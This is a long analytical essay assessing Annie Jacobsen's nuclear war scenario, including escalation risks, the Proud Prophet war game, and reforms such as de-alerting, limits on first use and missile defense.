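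Jacobsen thinks Russia would misread the silo missiles if the president used them. "How could it think anything else?" she asks. She points to Russia's unreliable satellites, which she says can show more missiles than there are. She adds that Vladimir Putin announced around 2022 that Russia would no longer wait to absorb an attack. Russian generals had long maintained that they would wait, though many American experts never believed them. Damage limitation adds to the danger. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue that a country expecting an American strike on its nuclear forces has a reason to launch them early.

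Russia, however, would know much of the context. By the time it detects the American missiles in Jacobsen's scenario, 41 minutes after the first launch, nuclear weapons have destroyed a power plant in California and the Pentagon. Jacobsen expects videos of the explosions to spread online. Retaliation would be an obvious explanation for the American launch, and a Russian commander would have to wonder why the United States had chosen that moment to attack Russia as well. He might still decide that waiting was too risky.

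A phone call could help, but Jacobsen gives an example of one that failed. In November 2022, news outlets wrongly reported that a Russian missile had hit Poland, a NATO member. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could not reach his Russian counterpart for 36 hours, according to Jacobsen in one interview, or "24 or 36" in another. In a nuclear attack, the two sides would have about half an hour. However, the example involves only one line between two generals, so it doesn't show that the presidents could not have spoken, and no one attacked during the delay. The incident is good evidence that communication can fail in a crisis, and some evidence that governments can wait when nothing forces them to act.

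### From one exchange to general war

Jacobsen's main evidence that a nuclear war cannot stay small is Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon war game. By her account, Ronald Reagan ordered the two-week game, and very senior officials took part. The players worked through several scenarios, with and without NATO involvement. "It only ends one way," she told 80,000 Hours. According to Jacobsen, the participant Paul Bracken wrote that every scenario ended in general nuclear war and that everyone left depressed.

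Outsiders can check very little of Bracken's account. The Pentagon declassified the record, which allowed him to discuss the game, but Jacobsen describes the released version as 98 percent blacked out. They cannot see what choices the players had, who argued for stopping, or how the organizers decided on the other side's moves. Several scenarios in one exercise are also not independent tests, since they may share the same players and assumptions.

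The game also took place when two superpowers were intensely hostile and the world had about 60,000 nuclear weapons, compared with roughly 12,500 when Jacobsen wrote. It may be good evidence of how a war between them would have escalated, but it is much weaker evidence that a North Korean attack would draw Russia in. Still, experienced officials apparently tried to control a nuclear war in the game and failed, which is a reason to doubt that it would be easy.

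Current officials do think that limits are possible. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Colby wants limited options that "stand the chance" of managing escalation and avoiding "an inexorable spiral", which falls short of saying that they would succeed. Kimball and Liang reply that there is no guarantee that even the smallest nuclear strike would stay limited, but they don't claim that none ever could.

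Jacobsen often quotes another warning, from Kehler: "Annie, the world could end in the next few hours." She told 80,000 Hours that he said this while they were discussing a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. He was describing how quickly such a war could destroy the world, not how likely a North Korean missile was to start one.

The likelihood of general war depends heavily on the odds of each step. If a nuclear reply, a Russian misreading and escalation each had a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) rather than 80 percent, general war would follow 73 percent of the time (0.9³) instead of about half. At 50 percent each, it would follow 12.5 percent of the time (0.5³). Reaching 95 percent would require about 98 percent at each step. Cowen's 65 percent for retaliation, with 90 percent for each of the other two steps, gives 53 percent.

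But the same arithmetic can understate the danger, because there may be more than one path to general war. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Jacobsen for 80,000 Hours, suggested that China might retaliate if fallout from North Korea killed millions of its people. If two independent paths each had a 30 percent chance of leading to general war, the chance that at least one did would be 51 percent (1 − 0.7²). Nobody knows the real figures. Even a one in eight chance of general war would be terrible enough to justify Jacobsen's alarm, but it would not justify her certainty.

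### The missing crisis

Reviewers have mostly admired the book's description of the system but disagreed about its value as a prediction. Writing for the Arms Control Association, Collina found that the interviews and research made the scenario "feel realistic and terrifying". Cowen called the book one of his favorites of the year. Ard found it gripping and informative, and its premise plausible, since North Korea has the missiles and does not announce its tests. But he was not persuaded that deterrence has failed as a theory. He argued that North Korea's leaders seem more interested in survival than suicide, and that an attack with no warning at all would be an enormous intelligence failure. He also wanted the book to offer more solutions.

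Bunk's *Slave to the Bomb* objects instead that the record of American leaders considering a first strike is more frightening than anything in Jacobsen's story. Harry Truman considered using atomic bombs in Korea, Richard Nixon proposed it in Vietnam, and Jimmy Carter seriously considered using tactical nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Iran. All three were ordinary politicians in wars or crises that were going badly, rather than what Jacobsen calls a "mad king", a ruler who attacks for no reason.

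Jacobsen left the politics out on purpose. She told 80,000 Hours that other authors had written about how a crisis might build, and that her war "doesn't need a reason to start". She told Cowen that she chose North Korea because it is new to nuclear weapons and lacks the decades of experience that have made a deliberate war between the United States and Russia less likely.

The choice makes for a clear story, but it leaves out the conditions in which her argument is strongest. Analysts would be very skeptical of a report of missiles on a quiet afternoon, but in the middle of a war the same report would look like what everyone had been expecting. Russia, too, would be more likely to assume that missiles coming toward it were an attack if it was already fighting the United States. Chambers and colleagues think a launch against a threat that does not exist is extremely unlikely, and worry more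 about a president misjudging the enemy's intentions in the confusion of a real conflict.

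## Reforms Jacobsen supports and others she discusses

Jacobsen is much surer that the system is dangerous than about what should replace it. She told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that "something must be done", then added that she was a journalist telling a story about what could happen.

### What she has endorsed

Jacobsen is most firmly committed to disarmament. On 19 May 2025 she told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that "the movement toward disarmament makes us all safer", and that once it began, a president would be far less likely to face the six-minute window. She doesn't insist on eliminating all nuclear weapons. She also wants the leaders of nuclear states to talk, and to treat each other as adversaries they can work with rather than as enemies, because in the Defense Department, she explained, an enemy is someone you kill.

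Letman interviewed her on the same day and asked whether the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for the countries that join it, offered a meaningful path to disarmament. "Absolutely it does," she said. She had spoken at a meeting of the treaty's members on 4 March 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the Third Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists her on a panel about the "fallacy" of a limited nuclear conflict. She nevertheless told Cowen that she is "not a peace activist". Her praise for the treaty is a form of advocacy, but she does not campaign for particular changes in US policy.

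She is less committed to other ideas. When Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours asked whether the United States should give Russia its early warning technology, Jacobsen didn't say yes or no. She suggested that the other nuclear powers could unite to make North Korea's behavior taboo, and mentioned "technology sharing" as one of many ideas that should be considered.

Jacobsen condemns launch on warning and sole authority, but in her interviews with Cowen, Letman and 80,000 Hours she does not back any bill or specific rule on launch authority. Cowen asked whom she would want advising a president in the six minutes available to decide, since the system won't be gone tomorrow. She answered that "no human should have that power". William Perry, her main source on what a president would do, goes further in *The Button* (2020), where he and Tom Collina propose limiting sole authority, banning launch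 on warning and retiring the silo missiles.

### Removing the reason to hurry

A president could end reliance on launch on warning by changing the orders to STRATCOM, without building or dismantling anything. Retaliation would wait until warheads had landed, and a false alarm would end by itself when nothing exploded. Opponents answer that launch on warning saves the silo missiles and deters an attack on them, and that this change would give up both benefits. Submarines could still retaliate, which answers most of that objection, as long as an order can reach them. The promise to wait would also be easy to break, because the missiles would be as ready as before and Russia would have no way to check that the orders had changed.

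De-alerting would make a fast launch physically impossible. Crews could, for example, lock a safety switch inside each silo, which someone would have to go there and reverse by hand. Preparing a launch would then take hours or days instead of minutes. The president would have more time to decide but could no longer launch in response to an attack before the enemy missiles landed. George H. W. Bush set a precedent in September 1991, when he took the bombers and 450 older silo missiles off alert.

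George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticized high alert before taking office, and both kept it. Jacobsen told 80,000 Hours that "no one I know has the answer" to why. The Pentagon's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gives a reason for Obama's decision. It considered reducing alert rates and decided against it, because an enemy might then have an incentive to attack before the United States had finished putting its forces back on alert. Less is on record about Bush's decision. In 2007 his administration told a United Nations committee that US forces had never been on "hair-trigger alert", which disputes the description but doesn't explain why he kept the policy. Either president may also have had reasons that he kept private.

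The 2010 argument is serious because two countries rushing to re-arm their missiles in a crisis could frighten each other into war. But it is weaker if de-alerting applies only to the silos, because an enemy who re-armed first would still face the submarines. The 1991 precedent does not settle the matter, since relations with Moscow were improving and neither side had reason to rush.

Retiring all the silo missiles, as Collina recommends, would change Jacobsen's scenario the most. It would end the pressure to "use them or lose them", and no American ICBMs would fly over Russia on their way to North Korea. It would also avoid much of the cost of Sentinel, the planned replacement missile, which the Pentagon estimated at about $141 billion in 2024. It would not protect Washington, so a president would still have to escape or hand over authority within minutes.

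Defenders of the silos reply that they would absorb enemy warheads. An enemy would need 900 warheads to aim two at each of the 450 silos, whereas the bombers and the submarines in port are all at a few bases. The silo missiles would also serve as a backup if someone learned to find submarines at sea. These are reasonable arguments for having the missiles, but not for launching them quickly, since the silos would absorb an attack whether or not their missiles had been launched.

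Official policy is moving away from retirement. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence, told lawmakers that the force must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, argues that even a modernized version of the present force might not be enough.

### Adding people to the decision

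Some reformers want the president to need the consent of a second official, usually the secretary of defense. This would have little downside for a first strike, because there would be time to ask. For retaliation, it would use up minutes, and exercises have often failed to get the advisers on the line at all. An enemy could also block a response by killing either person. Most proposals therefore don't require consent for retaliation. The president also appoints the secretary of defense and could fire one who refused.

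The other main proposal is to require a vote of Congress before the first use of nuclear weapons. Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* on 22 January 2025. It would bar federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Earlier versions date back to 2016, when Obama was president, according to the Council for a Livable World (2017), so the bill did not begin as a response to Donald Trump.

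A rule of this kind would not change the six-minute window, because a president answering a nuclear attack is not using nuclear weapons first. Congress also could not meet and vote in six minutes. In Jacobsen's scenario, the president gives the launch order after a warhead has exploded in California, and the bill would allow that order.

However, the bill's wording could reach further than its sponsors describe. It defines a first-use strike as one made before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike". Launch on warning stays legal if missiles in flight count as a strike. If only an explosion counts, launching on warning would itself be first use, and the president would have to wait for impact. Even after an explosion, the president would need confirmation from both officials, and the bill has no provision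 for what happens if they are dead or out of reach. A court would be unlikely to settle these questions during an attack, so Congress would do better to choose one meaning in advance.

Opponents of limits on first use worry most about allies. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea, Australia and NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and an ally that doubted this promise might build its own. In September 2026, Senators Mark Kelly and Thom Tillis introduced the *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026*, which credits the American guarantee with making allies less tempted to do so. Their bill would only state an opinion, but it has sponsors from both parties, while all seven senators behind Markey's bill caucus with the Democrats.

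Neither version of the first-use bill has advanced. PolicySoup, a bill tracker, still listed Markey's in committee in July 2026, and WTFVote, another tracker, showed no action beyond referral on Representative Ted Lieu's House version in May. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue that the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, increased the risk of a president with Trump's psychological traits using nuclear weapons unwisely. They are concerned about a first strike in a war that is going badly, a scenario Jacobsen's book leaves out.

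### Calls and shared warnings

Better communication would matter at a later step, when Russia sees American missiles coming and has to decide what they mean. Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963. Jacobsen objects to relying on it because a president would have to persuade his counterpart that the missiles were going elsewhere, and the two would need to trust each other already. She thinks that is impossible in the present climate.

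Shared warning data would require less trust, because a Russian officer could compare the president's assurance with a second set of sensor readings. Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2000 to set up a joint center in Moscow for this purpose, but it never opened. Each side would learn something about what the other's sensors can and cannot see, and might suspect that the other would send false data in a real attack. Even so, a joint center could help in the case Jacobsen worries about, in which Washington would want Moscow to see exactly where its missiles were going.

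Elbridge Colby said in August 2026 that arms control talks with China were still "realistic", according to Defense Daily. The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Lieu and Markey asked Trump in September to seek Xi Jinping's commitment to human control of nuclear launches.

### Shooting the missile down

If missile defense worked, a president could safely wait. Jacobsen doesn't believe it can work, and the interceptors' patchy record in rehearsed tests supports her. An interceptor has to hit a warhead moving at about 14,000 miles an hour, more than 500 miles up. She also fears a race between interceptors and warheads that would bankrupt the United States. At four interceptors per missile, as in her book, the present force of 44 could engage 11 missiles. Stopping 1,000 Russian warheads at that rate would take 4,000 interceptors.

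Cowen pointed to Israel's success with missile defense. Jacobsen correctly replied that Iron Dome was built for much shorter-range weapons. Cowen then asked why, if nuclear war is so terrible and so possible, she wasn't calling for 5 percent of GDP to be spent on protecting at least Washington and New York. She said she was no adviser on such things, and that defense was "not what the solution is".

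He deserved a better answer, because the attack in her book consists of a few missiles from a small arsenal. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean ICBMs would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. The top figure is about $27 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of GDP. Her warning about bankruptcy is much stronger when applied to a defense against Russia. Only a few orbiting interceptors are close enough to a given launch site at any moment, so stopping ten times as many missiles fired at once would take roughly ten times as many interceptors. Russia and China could also build more weapons in response, fearing that the United States meant to strike first and use its defenses against whatever survived.

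President Trump ordered a national missile shield in January 2025, and that May he announced a $175 billion design for it, called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in space. The Pentagon also plans to add 20 ground-based interceptors of a new type to the existing 44. Jacobsen concedes that nobody outside Golden Dome knows what it can do. Her strongest source against it is Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate and laser pioneer, who told her about a decade earlier that such a shield could not work. His judgment is weaker evidence about technology developed since then.

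### Reagan and *The Day After*

Ronald Reagan is Jacobsen's favorite evidence that people can change course. In her telling, he was a nuclear hawk until he watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and he then reached out to Mikhail Gorbachev. Together, she says, they reduced the world's warheads from 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,300 today.

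She quotes Reagan's diary entry for 10 October 1983 correctly but leaves out what follows, where he wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Hawks could agree with that conclusion as much as supporters of disarmament could.

The dates do not support a sudden conversion either. Reagan proposed eliminating a whole class of medium-range missiles in November 1981 and cutting long-range warheads by a third in May 1982. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Jacobsen quotes from his later statement with Gorbachev. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, 17 months after Reagan saw the film. Their 1986 talks at Reykjavik broke down over the space-based missile defense that Reagan refused to give up.

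The treaty they signed in 1987 eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Most of the fall from 70,000 warheads came later, under other presidents and after the Soviet Union collapsed. The film may well have strengthened a horror of nuclear war that Reagan already felt, but it is poor evidence that a story can change a president's mind.

Cowen drew a different lesson, that Reagan began with a big arms buildup and "you need to be strong first". Jacobsen replied, "Absolutely." The buildup did come first, but that alone doesn't show that it led the Soviets to negotiate. A new Soviet leader who wanted to spend less on weapons is at least as good an explanation. In both accounts, the leaders talked to each other before they cut any weapons, and talking is the part of Jacobsen's remedy that the history best supports.

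### Fewer weapons or more options

Cowen's main objection to disarmament was that some country might lose its second-strike capability as arsenals shrank, which would make a crisis more dangerous. He was glad that Israel now has one. Jacobsen answered "yes and no", brought up submarines and did not return to the point.

Whether he is right depends on which weapons are cut and how many. The United States could scrap all its silo missiles and lose little of its ability to retaliate, because it would still have its submarines. Much deeper cuts would be riskier. A country with 50 warheads on two submarines could lose half of them in port, and a rival that had secretly kept a few dozen extra would gain an advantage. The objection is therefore an argument against getting close to zero without strong inspections, and Jacobsen does not insist on zero. Cowen also suspects that states deprived of nuclear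 weapons would threaten each other with something else, perhaps biological weapons. Jacobsen called that a "different lane".

The prohibition treaty does not yet give an American president more time to decide or change any other step of the decision, because none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it. Its first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report, says the members adopted a declaration that calls nuclear deterrence a "fallacy". Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make the weapons shameful to own, which could matter over decades.

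Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to give the president more ways to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026 Colby announced a review of the guidance on using them, which Breaking Defense says the Pentagon will not publish. He stressed that he had no policy change to announce. But in September he told the Senate that the Pentagon was already "increasing" the president's options, according to testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). The emphasis is on tactical weapons, which are meant for use in a regional war.

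Colby agrees with part of Jacobsen's diagnosis. He fears a regional war more than a surprise mass attack, and said that leaders in a regional war might have very little time and could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack, according to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). But he concludes that the president needs smaller options that an enemy would find credible. Such options could help in Jacobsen's scenario, where the United States answers two missiles with 82 warheads, though they would also lengthen the Black Book, which the president would have only minutes to read.

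In *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley called on Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in November "to drop these plans immediately". Common Dreams quotes the objection that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable". Colby wants an enemy to believe this about American weapons, and the danger is that a president might believe it too.
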